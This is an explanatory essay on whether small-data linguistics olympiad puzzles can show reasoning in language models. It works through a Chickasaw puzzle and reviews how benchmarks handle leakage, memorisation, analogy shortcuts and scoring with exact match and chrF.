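# Whether small-data linguistic puzzles can separate reasoning from surface-pattern matching in language models

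## The puzzles, and what reasoning means in them

A Rosetta Stone puzzle consists of a few expressions in an unfamiliar language, their translations, and some new expressions for the solver to translate. Linguists write these puzzles for linguistics olympiads, contests for secondary-school students. Researchers also use them to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The examples should contain everything a solver needs. If they do, a model's answers suggest whether it could work out how the language works.

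Scores have risen sharply in six years. Şahin, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2020), in *PuzzLing Machines*, tried several kinds of translation program on about a hundred puzzles, and the best got 3.4% of the translations into English exactly right. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, gave language models the unpublished problems of that year's International Linguistics Olympiad. The contest's jury awarded 79.5 points out of 100 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and 70 points were enough for a gold medal. Better reasoning is one explanation, but a model can reach a right answer in other ways, and the 2020 programs' failures may have had little to do with reasoning.

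### A puzzle in Chickasaw

Şahin and colleagues begin with a puzzle in Chickasaw, a Native American language of the Muskogean family. Its author is Tom Payne of the University of Oregon, according to the project's website, UKP Lab's *PuzzLing Machines 1.0*. The solver sees seven pairs:

| | English | Chickasaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The dog chases the cat. | Ofi’at kowi’ã lhiyohli. |
| 2 | The cat chases the dog. | Kowi’at ofi’ã lhiyohli. |
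| 3 | The dog stinks. | Ofi’at shoha. |
| 4 | The woman loves the man. | Ihooat hattakã hollo. |
| 5 | I chase her/him. | Lhiyohlili. |
| 6 | She/he chases me. | Salhiyohli. |
| 7 | She/he dances. | Hilha. |

Three more sentences then need translating into Chickasaw, and three into English.

Pairs 1 and 2 describe the same chase with the roles reversed. *Lhiyohli* stays at the end of both sentences, so it is probably the verb, "chases". That leaves *ofi’* and *kowi’* for the dog and the cat, but these two pairs do not show which is which, since Chickasaw might put either the chaser or the chased first. Pair 3 contains *ofi’* and mentions a dog but no cat, so *ofi’* means "dog", *kowi’* means "cat" and *shoha* means "stinks". Pair 1 then shows that the word order is subject, object, verb, where English has subject, verb, object. It also shows that the subject ends in *-at* and the object in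 *-ã*.

Every word in pair 4 is new, so the solver can read it only with the rules just found. *Ihooat* comes first and ends in *-at*, so *ihoo* means "woman". *Hattak* then means "man", and *hollo* means "loves".

The last three pairs are single words. *Lhiyohlili* is the verb "chases" with an extra *-li* at the end, and *salhiyohli* is the same verb with *sa-* at the front. Each of these two words has only one added piece, but its translation mentions two people, so *sa-* could mean either "me" or "she/he". In pair 7, *hilha* means "she/he dances" with no noun and no *sa-*. Chickasaw therefore leaves out "she" and "he", and *sa-* must be "me". The verb in pairs 1 and 2 likewise has no mark for the one being chased, so *-li* must be "I". As Şahin and colleagues point out, nobody can work out *sa-* without first finding the verb and noticing the missing pronoun. A hasty solver could also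 mistake the *-li* already at the end of *lhiyohli* for "I", although in pair 1 a dog does the chasing.

The six answers follow from these rules:

| Question | Answer | What the solver needs |
|---|---|---|
| The man loves the woman. | Hattakat ihooã hollo. | word order, *-at* and *-ã* |
| The cat stinks. | Kowi’at shoha. | *-at* on the subject |
| I love her/him. | Holloli. | *-li* on a different verb |
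| Ihooat sahollo. | The woman loves me. | *sa-* on a different verb |
| Ofi’at hilha. | The dog dances. | a noun where "she/he" went unspoken |
| Kowi’ã lhiyohlili. | I chase the cat. | *-ã* on the object, *-li* for "I" |

### Induction, deduction and surface-pattern matching

Reasoning in a puzzle like this means induction and deduction together. The solver uses induction to infer general rules, such as the word order or the meaning of a suffix, from the seven pairs. The solver then uses deduction to apply those rules and derive the form or meaning of a new expression like *holloli*.

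Şahin and colleagues call the skill that their puzzles test "deductive", which is a loose use of the word. Apart from the reading of pair 4, the solver uses deduction only at the end, to get the answers from the completed rules. The rest is induction. The distinction matters because a correct deduction from the right rules cannot produce a wrong answer, while an induction goes beyond its evidence and can be wrong however careful the solver is.

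In the Chickasaw puzzle, the rule that *sa-* means "me" and *-li* means "I" fits all seven sentences and gives all six answers, but it fails for some other verbs. A word list in the UCLA Phonetics Lab Archive has *hakloli*, "I listen to it", with *-li* for "I" as in the puzzle. It also has *sahashaa*, "I'm angry", and *sahimitta*, "I'm young", where *sa-* marks an "I" that English treats as the subject, so a solver who used the rule to say "I'm angry" would get it wrong.

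Sánchez and colleagues are drawn to the puzzles mainly because they require induction. Most tests of reasoning in language models come from mathematics and programming, where the model is given the rules and has to apply them, whereas the solver of a linguistic puzzle has to discover them first.

A solver that matches surface patterns instead goes by the resemblance or frequency of strings, without rules that account for all the examples. One of the programs from 2020 was a small Transformer, the type of neural network that underlies today's language models. For "The cat stinks" it produced *ofi’at shoha*, for "I love her/him" *lhiyohlili*, and for *Ofi’at hilha* "the cat chases the dog". Şahin and colleagues gave the program some credit because, in their reading, it had learned that subjects take *-at*, that objects take *-ã* and that *-li* expresses "I", and had merely confused some words.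 However, all six of its outputs are word-for-word copies of sentences from the seven pairs. *Ofi’at shoha* has the right ending because pair 3 has it. A program that had no rule for endings and just returned a sentence from its examples could have produced the same six outputs, so they are not evidence that the Transformer had learned any grammar.

Copying whole sentences cannot solve this puzzle, because none of the answers is among the pairs. But a solver could answer "The cat stinks" by copying words, putting *kowi'at* from pair 2 beside *shoha* from pair 3 without knowing what *-at* does. Bozhanov and Derzhanski (2013), in *Rosetta Stone Linguistic Problems*, advise puzzle writers against questions that a solver can answer by simple analogy with the data. The solver should have to build forms, or combinations of forms, that the data do not contain. By that standard "The cat stinks" is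 a weak question and "I love her/him" is a better one, since *hollo* appears in the pairs only in its bare form. Şahin and colleagues expected the small number of examples to make it impossible to exploit surface patterns. Having few examples does make that harder, but how much harder depends on the question.

### Where the puzzles come from

Exercises of this kind are older than the contests. The American linguist H. A. Gleason published a workbook of them in 1955, and Andrei Zaliznyak (1963) explained their purpose in *Лингвистические задачи* ("Linguistic Problems"). Most exercises for linguistics students at the time used the student's own language or a well-known European one, which made it hard to separate the linguistic task from a test of whether the student knew the language. Zaliznyak instead used languages the student did not know and put every fact needed for the solution in the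 problem itself. Researchers who test language models have much the same concern today and have adopted his approach.

The first linguistics olympiad took place in Moscow in 1965. Alfred Zhurinsky, then a linguistics student, had the idea, and the mathematician Vladimir Uspensky guided the project, according to the International Linguistics Olympiad's *History*. Bulgaria has held contests since 1982, and Oregon and the Netherlands started their own later. The international contest began in 2003 with 33 participants from six countries. In 2026 it had 255 participants from 46 countries.

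Bozhanov and Derzhanski, who wrote their guide as members of its problem committee, give two requirements for a good problem. It must be self-sufficient, so that people can solve it without knowing the language or any linguistics beyond what schools teach, and it must be unambiguous, with only one plausible explanation of the data. Derzhanski coined the name "Rosetta Stone" for the translation type in 2004, after the stone whose parallel texts helped Jean-François Champollion decipher Ancient Egyptian.

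The second requirement is harder to meet. Puzzle writers call a rule a "parasitic solution" if it plausibly explains the data but is false of the language. Bozhanov and Derzhanski describe a draft problem on Inuktitut, an Inuit language that uses a special construction with certain kinds of object. Every verb in that construction happened to begin with a vowel, so a solver could reasonably conclude that the vowel determined the construction. The writer ruled this out by adding a sentence whose verb began with a consonant. Writers usually find such flaws by having people try the problem before the contest. *Лингвистические задачи*, an entry in the Russian online encyclopedia Krugosvet, mentions the search for parasitic solutions as one purpose of this testing.

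The Chickasaw puzzle also allows a parasitic solution. Suppose a solver thinks that *-at* goes on the first noun in a sentence and *-ã* on the second, whatever their roles. Pairs 1 to 4 all fit this rule. The last question, *Kowi'ã lhiyohlili*, does not, because its only noun ends in *-ã*. A careful solver would notice this and correct the rule. But a solver who ignored the ending would still translate the sentence as "I chase the cat", and would get six answers right despite using a false rule.

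Self-sufficiency also has a limit, which Zaliznyak saw from the start. His first problem gives twelve Basque sentences without translations, one of which contains a grammatical mistake that the solver has to find and correct. In a preface to a later edition, Uspensky recalls thinking this was nonsense, since for all he knew the mistake might be correct Basque. He then solved the problem, as did nearly everyone else who tried. The mistake is in the fifth sentence, where two nouns in *-ak* appear with the verb form *zuen*. The three other sentences with two such nouns have *ditu* or *zituen*, and the only other sentence with *zuen* has a second noun in *-a*. Logic alone cannot show that the fifth sentence is wrong, because an invented code could contain any exception. The solver must also expect human languages to be regular in certain ways. Zaliznyak argued that people rely on such expectations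 in all problems of this type, often while believing they have used only logic.

So a solver needs no knowledge of the puzzle language but does need some general idea of what languages are like. UKP Lab also allows for this, listing "common-sense about natural languages" next to logic. A language model presumably gets this general idea from its training text, much as a teenager gets it from speaking and from school, so it would be unfair to count it against the model. But needing it does mean that a puzzle never tests reasoning without any prior knowledge of language.

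### Right answers by other routes

Language knowledge is what a model learned in training about the puzzle language or its relatives. Olympiads try to exclude such knowledge by choosing obscure languages and rarely using one twice. In *From Rosetta to Match-Up*, Majmudar, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 206 languages in 235 problems from the UK olympiad, and 186 of those languages appear in only one problem. Bozhanov and Derzhanski write that contestants who guess at the grammar from what they know of the language family are as likely to be hurt by it as helped.

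That protection works for the school students the contests are meant for, but a language that is unfamiliar to them may be familiar to a language model, which has read far more. Few British teenagers can read Polish, the subject of a 2015 UK problem, but a model trained on a large part of the web has probably seen a great deal of it. Şahin and colleagues' collection includes Turkish, Hungarian and Danish. Sánchez and colleagues even found small amounts of text labelled as Yup’ik and Yélî Dnye, much rarer languages from the 2026 international contest, in public collections of web pages. A model that knows the language can translate the new sentences without using the examples.

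Memorisation is narrower than language knowledge, because a model can reproduce a puzzle or its answers from its training data without any other knowledge of the language. The Chickasaw puzzle dates from 2005 and has been on the web for years, and the 2020 paper prints all six answers. A current model could reproduce *Hattakat ihooã hollo* from memory and be unable to answer a seventh question. Sánchez and colleagues avoided this by using problems that nobody outside the olympiad had seen. Members of the olympiad's jury and problem committee uploaded them to a private dataset that neither the participants nor the other organisers could access. New problems do not rule out language knowledge, however, since the training data may include other material on the language.

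Finally, a solver can be right by luck, though blind guessing rarely works when the solver has to write out a translation. One program that Şahin and colleagues tested picked words at random from the puzzle's vocabulary, and it got 0.4% of the translations into English exactly right and 0.0% of those into the puzzle language. Guessing works more often for a solver who has solved part of the puzzle. A solver who knows the three words in "The man loves the woman" and puts the verb last, but has not worked out the endings, can order the nouns in two ways and assign *-at* and *-ã* in two ways, so a guess succeeds one time in four. Guessing is also easier when the question has a closed set of answers. In the Polish problem, the solver matches six Polish sentences to six English ones. A random matching gets one of them right on average, but gets all six right only one time in 720.

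### Two kinds of error

A benchmark separates reasoning from surface-pattern matching only if solvers that reason pass it and solvers that do not reason fail it.

Language knowledge, memorisation and luck all lead to the first error, as do questions that a solver can answer by recombining words from the examples. This was a minor concern while scores were close to zero, but it is a serious one for a model that earns a medal. To rule out these other ways of reaching the answer, researchers write new puzzles, respell the puzzle language, or remove the examples and see what the model can still answer.

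The second error has received less attention, but there is plenty of evidence for it. People who can certainly reason often do badly on these problems. At the 2012 international contest, whose contestants had mostly qualified through national olympiads, the average score on the best-solved problem was 9.60 out of 20, according to Bozhanov and Derzhanski. Such low scores are better explained by hard problems and short time than by an inability to reason.

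Language models also lose points in ways that no student would. In the tests by Sánchez and colleagues, the model GLM 4.7 Flash put its answers into the required layout in only about a fifth of the tasks and got none of them exactly right, so its score does not show how much of the linguistics it had worked out. Models also lost points because of a common setting that makes them less likely to repeat characters they have just written. Words in many puzzle languages often repeat characters (*lhiyohlili* has *li* twice in a row), so this setting pushes a model away from correct spellings. The leading entries from teams with small models had switched it off.

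A wrong answer also doesn't show which step failed. A solver who writes *Hattakat ihooat hollo* for "The man loves the woman" may have missed the rule that objects take *-ã*, or found it and then made a mistake in applying it.

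## How the benchmarks are built

*PuzzLing Machines*, the 2020 collection that contains the Chickasaw puzzle, is one of the earliest benchmarks made from olympiad puzzles. Its designers argued that the puzzles test reasoning because the examples give just enough information to solve them, simple analogy cannot produce the answers, and no other data exists from which a program could learn shortcuts. Later designers chose other puzzles and took more precautions but kept most of this argument.

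### PuzzLing Machines

Şahin and colleagues took their puzzles from a public database, run by the organisers of the North American olympiad, of problems from the international contest and from national ones in countries such as Brazil, India and Estonia. They searched it for translation and matching puzzles and kept those available in English that came with an expert's solution. They left out some puzzles in picture scripts because the benchmark consists of plain text.

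This left 96 puzzles in 81 languages from 39 language families. Thirteen of the languages are Indo-European, like English, but many families have only one language in the set, so what a solver learns about one language is of limited use for the next. In Dyirbal, an Australian language, for example, the object comes first in the sentence, and one noun class covers women together with dangerous animals and objects.

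Each puzzle consists of training pairs, which are the examples with their translations, and test pairs, which are the questions with their answers. There are 1,559 training pairs and 752 test pairs, or about 16 and 8 per puzzle. In 63% of the questions, the solver translates from English into the puzzle language. The expressions are short, with a median of four words in English and two in the puzzle language, where one word often expresses what English needs several words to say. For example, a single word of Zoque, a Mexican language, means "only for the tooth".

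Some of the 96 puzzles began as matching puzzles, which give the sentences and their translations in separate, shuffled lists. A contestant first works out which sentence goes with which translation, and then translates new sentences. Şahin and colleagues paired them using the published solutions, so a solver of the benchmark version starts at the second step. This removes part of the reasoning, because the solver of a shuffled puzzle has to work out the pairing and the vocabulary together. Nobody can tell which word means "cat" without some idea of which sentences mention a cat.

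Majmudar and colleagues made the opposite conversion, turning 96 Rosetta Stone puzzles from the UK olympiad into matching puzzles. They added the answers to the examples and shuffled the English side. A puzzle in Gilbertese, an Austronesian language of Kiribati, had ten examples and two questions, and became twelve sentences to match with twelve translations. The solver now has to find the pairing but no longer has to write any Gilbertese. Two experienced student solvers did equally well in both formats, but each format leaves out a step that the other requires, so this does not show that pairing is easy. Both the students and the language models tended to get a matching puzzle either completely right or completely wrong, as expected when every pairing restricts the others.

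Şahin and colleagues withhold only the answers to the test questions, whereas machine learning researchers normally withhold the whole test set until they test a program. The questions are part of the puzzle because a sentence to translate into English may contain a word that the solver needs when translating in the other direction. Questions can also provide evidence about grammar. For example, the first noun in *Kowi'ã lhiyohlili* does not take *-at*, which contradicts the false rule that the first noun always does.

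*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes all of a problem's questions in every prompt, because some depend on earlier ones. A researcher who gives a model the examples and only one question at a time may therefore withhold evidence that the puzzle's writer meant the solver to have. *Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ramji and Ramji, 2024), by contrast, describes a typical problem as a set of examples with one phrase to translate.

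About half of the puzzles in *PuzzLing Machines* also have notes, mostly on pronunciation. A few of these matter for the solution, such as those that introduce a letter missing from the examples. *DUET* (2026), a paper on splitting words into their parts, reports a manual check of 86 of the puzzles. The check found missing notes, incomplete lists of accepted answers and some wrong official answers, even though a second person had verified every transcription in 2020. A perfect solver would therefore have lost points on the original version. After corrections, 81 puzzles with 648 questions remained.

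### The later benchmarks

All the puzzles in *PuzzLing Machines* were already public, along with their solutions, so they may be in a model's training data, a problem researchers call leakage. *Probing Large Language Models in Reasoning and Translating Complex Linguistic Puzzles* (2025) describes 86 of the puzzles as "unlabeled", which suggests that the benchmark's public files omit their answers. Omitting them does little to prevent leakage, because the olympiads publish the same answers.

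Chi and colleagues wrote new puzzles for modeLing (2024) to avoid leakage. All are of the Rosetta Stone type and use real languages such as Rapa Nui. LingOly (Bean et al., 2024) uses past problems from the UK olympiad in six formats, including some in which the solver continues a pattern of word forms or works with texts entirely in the unknown language. *Linguini* (Sánchez, Alastruey et al., 2024) and *IOLBENCH* (Goyal and Dan, 2025) use past problems from the international olympiad. Khouja and colleagues respelled UK problems so that a model would not recognise the language, and the 2026 challenge used problems the olympiad had not yet released.

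| Benchmark | Source | Size | Formats | Protection against leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| modeLing (2024) | its own authors | 48 puzzles | Rosetta Stone only | new puzzles |
| LingOly (2024) | UK olympiad | 1,133 questions | six, including Rosetta Stone and matching | no-context test |
| Linguini (2024) | international olympiad, 2003–2023 | 894 questions in 160 problems, 75 languages | translation, matching, filling blanks, converting numbers | mostly rare languages; no-context test |
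| IOLBENCH (2025) | international olympiad, 2004–2023 | 1,250 items, 52 of them with images | short answers, long answers, explanations | mostly rare languages |
| LingOly-TOO (2025) | 82 UK olympiad problems | 6,995 questions with answers, counting each respelling | written answers and multiple choice | obfuscation; language names removed |
| IOL-AI Challenge (2026) | international olympiad, 2026 | 5 problems with 14 tasks | translation, matching, filling blanks | unreleased problems |

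In a no-context test, researchers ask the puzzle's questions without the examples to see what a model can answer from memory. The test detects leakage but does not prevent it.

The sizes in the table count different things. The international olympiad sets five individual problems and one team problem a year, so the 1,250 items in *IOLBENCH* must be parts of problems. *Linguini* lists three parts of a single Basque problem from 2012 as separate problems. LingOly-TOO started from 1,005 questions and has up to six respelled copies of each. These differences matter because answers to questions from the same puzzle tend to be right or wrong together. A solver who misses the rule for object endings loses every question that depends on it, so a thousand questions from a hundred puzzles provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones would. Majmudar and colleagues treat the whole puzzle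 as the unit, because contestants need all its examples to find the patterns and cannot solve its questions in isolation.

The designers also differed on what to leave out. For *Linguini*, Sánchez and colleagues dropped questions with images, questions that ask only for an explanation, and any type of question that occurred just once. Goyal and Dan kept 52 items with images and 31 that ask for an explanation. *LOBSTER* (2025), a benchmark with puzzles from over 90 languages, evaluates explanations as well as final answers.

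New puzzles protect against memorisation only until someone publishes them. When Ramji and Ramji tested models on modeLing in 2024, they relied on its having just come out, which is no protection with models trained since. The 2026 challenge was stricter. Teams could submit programs up to ten times a day, and the programs ran without network access. Teams saw their scores on eight of the tasks but not on the other six until the end, so nobody could adjust a program to fit those six. Keeping problems secret also limits how many there are, and Sánchez and colleagues warn that five problems are too few for small differences in score to mean much.

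### Whether the examples are minimal

Şahin and colleagues describe the examples in a puzzle as a minimal set that is "just enough" to work out the translations. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, examined this idea in 53 Rosetta Stone puzzles from the UK olympiad. They gave each example a damage score for its removal, equal to the number of questions for which the question or its answer contains a word found only in that example. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third example contains *hoti*, "is", and two questions need it, so that example scores at least two.

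In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example had a score above zero, meaning that removing it would lose a needed word. In the other seven, any single example could be removed without losing a needed word, so those puzzles are not minimal by this measure. The 46 may not be minimal either, since a puzzle with one indispensable example can still contain several unnecessary ones.

The score counts whole words, which Majmudar and Filatova call a first approximation. The Chickasaw puzzle shows how rough it is. If we count Chickasaw words, pair 6 scores zero, because *salhiyohli* appears in none of the questions or answers. Yet pair 6 is the only example with *sa-*, and without it nobody could work out that *Ihooat sahollo* means "The woman loves me". Pair 2 scores one, because only pair 2 contains *kowi'at*, which the solver needs for "The cat stinks". But a solver without pair 2 could still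 guess *kowi'at* after seeing two subjects in *-at* and two objects in *-ã*. Pair 2 makes the guess certain, because it is the only example in which nouns change their endings when they change roles. A good puzzle writer will often include an example like this, which is useful but not strictly necessary.

### How far simple analogy gets

Şahin and colleagues also say that nobody can produce the answers "through simple analogy". They did not test this claim, but their example is short enough to check by hand.

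From pair 1 to pair 2, the dog and the cat change places in the English. In the Chickasaw, *ofi'* and *kowi'* change places while the endings stay where they were. The same exchange works on pair 4:

| | Chickasaw | English |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | ofi'-at kowi'-ã lhiyohli | The dog chases the cat. |
| Pair 2 | kowi'-at ofi'-ã lhiyohli | The cat chases the dog. |
| Pair 4 | ihoo-at hattak-ã hollo | The woman loves the man. |
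| Question | hattak-at ihoo-ã hollo | The man loves the woman. |

The last line is the official answer. The solver can reach it without knowing which noun means "woman", what the endings do or which word is the verb. Splitting the words doesn't take grammar either, since *ofi'at* and *ofi'ã* both begin with *ofi'* and the rest is the ending. "I love her/him" is nearly as easy, because *hollo* becomes *holloli* just as *lhiyohli* becomes *lhiyohlili*. The solver does need to know that *hollo* means "loves", though, which its place at the end of the sentence suggests.

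Analogy over whole words is much less successful. Swapping the two nouns of pair 4 as whole words gives *Hattakã ihooat hollo*, which is wrong, and the correct forms *hattakat* and *ihooã* do not appear in the examples. So the claim holds only against analogy over whole words, and only for half of the questions. "The man loves the woman", "I love her/him" and *Ihooat sahollo* each involve a word form that is missing from the examples. The other three questions use only words from the examples.

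*Ihooat sahollo* is the hardest to translate by analogy. By comparison with *salhiyohli*, "she/he chases me", *sahollo* should mean "she/he loves me". The solver must then notice that a noun can replace "she/he" and know that *ihoo* means "woman", not "man". By then the solver has worked out much of the grammar.

A solver who swaps stems has done a little induction, because splitting words into parts requires some. But that solver has no rule for when a noun takes *-at* and when it takes *-ã*. Translating "I love the woman", for example, would expose this. The puzzle's rules give *Ihooã holloli*, because the woman is the object. A solver who copies the noun from pair 4, or who thinks the first noun always takes *-at*, would write *Ihooat holloli*.

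Other puzzles in the collection are harder to solve this way. In Wembawemba, an Australian language, the noun suffix meaning "his", "her" or "its" has six forms: *-nyuk* after a vowel, *-duk* after *n*, *-nuk* after *r*, *-buk* after *m*, *-guk* after *ng* and *-uk* after any other sound. A solver who takes the *-uk* of *wutyupuk*, "his/her/its stomach", and adds it to a noun ending in *m* will be wrong. But if the examples include another noun ending in *m*, the solver can copy its suffix and be right without knowing the rule. The difficulty therefore depends on which words the puzzle's writer picked for the questions, which a benchmark score doesn't show.

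### What a pretrained model brings with it

In some large benchmarks, a program can learn from thousands of examples that certain words tend to go with certain answers, and then score well without understanding the questions. Şahin and colleagues reasoned that this could not happen with a puzzle, because its few examples are the only training data that exist.

The reasoning is sound for a program trained only on the puzzle's own pairs, because seven sentences of Chickasaw are too few for reliable statistics about which words go together. But Şahin and colleagues had already relaxed that condition in 2020. Two of their systems used RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large amount of English text, and another used text from Wikipedia. This was fair, since the contestants also know English. None of this text was included to teach the programs the puzzle languages.

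Today's language models already know many languages, and benchmark designers can't remove that knowledge for a test. Khouja and colleagues point out that a Welsh puzzle would be trivial for GPT-5 because the model can already translate Welsh. Knowing a related language also helps, and Ramji and Ramji designed a method that uses this. Given a puzzle in Montenegrin, the model identifies the language as Slavic, writes more examples in a Slavic language it knows better, such as Croatian, and then solves the puzzle using both sets of examples. The solution then no longer comes only from the puzzle's own examples, though the method may be a sensible way to translate Montenegrin.

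A self-contained puzzle can be solved without outside knowledge, but a solver who has such knowledge can still use it. Some designers overlook this because they don't distinguish between not needing outside knowledge and not benefiting from it. Goyal and Dan write that olympiad problems are self-contained and thereby remove the effect of earlier knowledge. *The Linguistics Olympiads* (2026) likewise says the problems are valuable for testing language models because they are self-contained.

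Choosing rare languages reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Sánchez and colleagues gave nine large models four-option multiple-choice questions about the five languages of the 2026 olympiad, where guessing would score 25%. The models scored between 73% and 94% on facts such as a language's family or the region where people speak it, and between 38% and 75% when they had to pick out a real word of the language. The second result is harder to interpret, because a model might recognise a word from the general look of the language without having seen that word before.

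Such knowledge does not seem to explain the best results. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the real word 52.5% of the time, well below GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6, but solved the problems better than either. Across the nine models, those that picked the real word more often tended to score higher on the problems, with a correlation of 0.38. This is weak evidence with so few models, and stronger models might be better at both tasks.

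In Majmudar and Filatova's experiment, three models often answered correctly without an example that the damage score marked as indispensable. Language knowledge or memorisation could explain this, as could ordinary reasoning over parts of words, as with the guess at *kowi'at*. The damage score is based on whole words, so it cannot take such reasoning into account.

Sánchez and colleagues concede in *Linguini* that some problems require basic knowledge of speech sounds as well as a general idea of what languages are like. In one problem, on Terenâ, a language of Brazil, certain words change their first consonant. The solver has to see that *t* is the voiceless partner of *d*, meaning that the mouth makes both sounds the same way but the vocal cords vibrate only for *d*. The solver must also see why *n*, which has no such partner in the language, disappears. A teenager can discover this by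 saying the sounds aloud, but a language model has to get it from its training.

### Many grammars fit the same examples

A solver that has no language knowledge and has never seen the puzzle cannot deduce the answers from the examples by logic alone. Call the example sentences *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and their translations *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, and let a grammar be any function *f* from sentences to translations with *f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every example. For any new sentence *x* and any string *y*, some grammar gives *f*(*x*) = *y*, because the examples don't constrain the translation of *x*. To reach one answer, the solver must prefer some grammars to others, and two solvers will agree only if their preferred grammars give *x* the same translation.

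Most of the rival grammars are absurd, but some are not. The Chickasaw examples contain the noun for "man" only as *hattakã*, an object. It could belong to a class of nouns that have the same form as subject and object, like Latin *bellum*, "war". In that case, "The man loves the woman" would be *Hattakã ihooã hollo*, and none of the seven pairs would contradict this grammar. Solvers reject it because it is more complicated than it needs to be. They may also assume that a fair puzzle writer would have included an example of the second class if there were one. The second assumption is about puzzles, not languages, and people learn it from practice. According to Sánchez and colleagues, working through old problems is the most common way to prepare for the international olympiad.

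Solvers also favour rules that are natural in human languages. For example, the vowel in the Turkish suffix *-siz* ("without") depends on the last vowel of the word it attaches to: *-siz* follows *e* or *i*, *-suz* follows *o* or *u*, *-süz* follows *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* follows *a* or *ı*. The two vowels in each pair have similar tongue positions and lip shapes, so a solver who sees *-siz* only after *i* can infer that it also follows *e*. Khouja and colleagues had to allow for this when they respelled a Turkish puzzle. They write that breaking up the pairs would make the puzzle much harder and perhaps impossible. Any consistent respelling would preserve the patterns of identical and different letters, so this added difficulty suggests that solvers rely on more than logic.

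The benchmarks mostly assume that this shared preference leads everyone to the same answer. Ramji and Ramji say they are unsure whether some questions have several correct answers, and that they assume one for each. Explanations of the rules can also differ. Goyal and Dan discuss a Persian problem with two words for "under", *zir-e* in "the cat under the bed" and *pa:in-e* in "the house under the mountain". They say *zir-e* means direct physical contact, but a cat under a bed need not touch it. A contrast between "directly beneath" and "at the foot of" fits these two phrases at least as well.

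Olympiad writers sometimes turn the uncertainty into a question. Goyal and Dan use a 2012 problem on Rotuman, a language of Fiji, as an illustration. It gives compounds in which the first word loses its final vowel, such as *a'öf fau*, "year's end" (literally "exhaust year"). Several different full words would shorten to *a'öf*, so contestants cannot work out the full word for "to exhaust" from the data. They are told this and asked to give every theoretically possible form, of which the official solution lists six.

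## Scoring the answers, and the first baselines

At a linguistics olympiad, experts mark the papers by hand. Contestants get full marks for the exact solution with a correct explanation of the rules behind it, and some marks for a partial solution or a sound piece of explanation. Şahin and colleagues had no experts to mark the answers to *PuzzLing Machines*, so they used a program to compare each answer with the official one. They tried nine measures from machine translation research and kept the four that correlated least with one another. Two of those, exact match and chrF, are still the usual measures for these puzzles.

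### Exact match

An answer's exact-match score is 1 if it is identical to an accepted answer and 0 otherwise. A system's score is the average over all questions, usually given as a percentage. Some questions have several accepted answers. In *PuzzLing Machines*, for example, a solver may translate the Basque sentence *Umea etorri da* as "The child has come" or "The child has arrived".

Şahin and colleagues consider exact match their most meaningful measure. The answers are short and a good puzzle has only one solution, so a solver who has found the rules should be able to write exactly the right words. Khouja and colleagues give no partial credit in LingOly-TOO. They argue that the right answer is often a word from the puzzle with a small change, so a solver who reasons wrongly can still come close to it.

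A solver who found every rule but one may get the same zero as a solver who found none. Khouja and colleagues accept this drawback and add that the score gives little insight into how a model went wrong.

Exact match can also be too generous. Blackfoot, a North American language, has one verb form for "we camped" when "we" means "you and I" and another when it means "someone else and I". The examples in *PuzzLing Machines* mark this difference with a notation on the English "we", but the scoring program ignores the notation in answers. A solver can therefore translate both forms as "We camped" and be marked correct on both without noticing the difference.

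The score also depends on how the answers are averaged. In LingOly-TOO, Khouja and colleagues average within each question, then within each problem, then over all 82 problems, so a long problem counts no more than a short one. Suppose a model gets all twelve answers right in one problem and all four wrong in another. It has answered 75% of the items correctly, but the average of its two problem scores is 50%.

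### chrF

Popović (2015), in *CHRF*, proposed a measure that gives partial credit for shared spelling. The scoring program cuts both the solver's answer and the accepted answer into overlapping sequences of characters. Precision, *P*, is the share of the sequences in the solver's answer that also occur in the accepted answer. Recall, *R*, is the share of the sequences in the accepted answer that also occur in the solver's answer. The score combines them:

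chrF = (1 + β²) · *P* · *R* / (β² · *P* + *R*)

Recall gets β times as much weight as precision. The program calculates *P* and *R* for sequences of several lengths and averages them. The usual settings are lengths from one to six characters and β = 2, according to *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, a help page for Language Weaver's translation software.

Khouja and colleagues explain their objection to partial credit with a puzzle on Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua. The question asks for "your iguana", where "your" refers to several people. The puzzle gives *kahma*, "iguana", and the possessive *-mana-* goes inside the noun, so the answer is *kah-mana-ma*, or *kahmanama*. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, answered *kahmana*. Using only pairs of characters, the calculation is short:

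| | Character pairs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer, *kahmana* | ka, ah, hm, ma, an, na | 6 |
| Accepted answer, *kahmanama* | ka, ah, hm, ma, an, na, am, ma | 8 |

All six pairs in the model's answer occur in the accepted answer, so *P* = 6/6 = 1. The accepted answer has eight pairs, so *R* = 6/8 = 0.75. With β = 2, the score is 5 × 1 × 0.75 / (4 × 1 + 0.75), or about 0.79. Using all lengths from one to six, rather than only pairs, gives a score of about 0.72.

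Khouja and colleagues point out that the possessive in this answer has the wrong form and is in the wrong place, so the score is high. Some of the overlap is a coincidence. If the model added *-na* to the end of *kahma*, then the *ma* in its answer is the end of the noun, whereas the first *ma* in *kahmanama* belongs to the possessive. A solver who copied *kahma* from the puzzle without adding a possessive would still get 0.56 on character pairs.

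The Chickasaw puzzle shows the same problem. The table below gives the small Transformer's three answers in Chickasaw, followed by one from the program that picked words at random. The scores use character pairs and β = 2, and ignore spaces and capitalization.

| Accepted answer | System's answer | Meaning of the system's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hattakat ihooã hollo (The man loves the woman) | ihooat hattakã hollo | The woman loves the man | 0.82 |
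| Kowi'at shoha (The cat stinks) | ofi'at shoha | The dog stinks | 0.74 |
| Holloli (I love her/him) | lhiyohlili | I chase her/him | 0.15 |
| Hattakat ihooã hollo (The man loves the woman) | ihooat lhiyohli hollo salhiyohli ofi'at | none (random words) | 0.44 |

All four answers score zero on exact match. The sentence that reverses who loves whom gets the highest score, because it contains nearly the same letters as the right answer. The second and third answers each have one wrong word, but the third scores far lower because *hollo* and *lhiyohli* have no character pair in common. The third even scores lower than the random words. These differences come from the spelling of the Chickasaw words and have little to do with how much grammar a solver has found.

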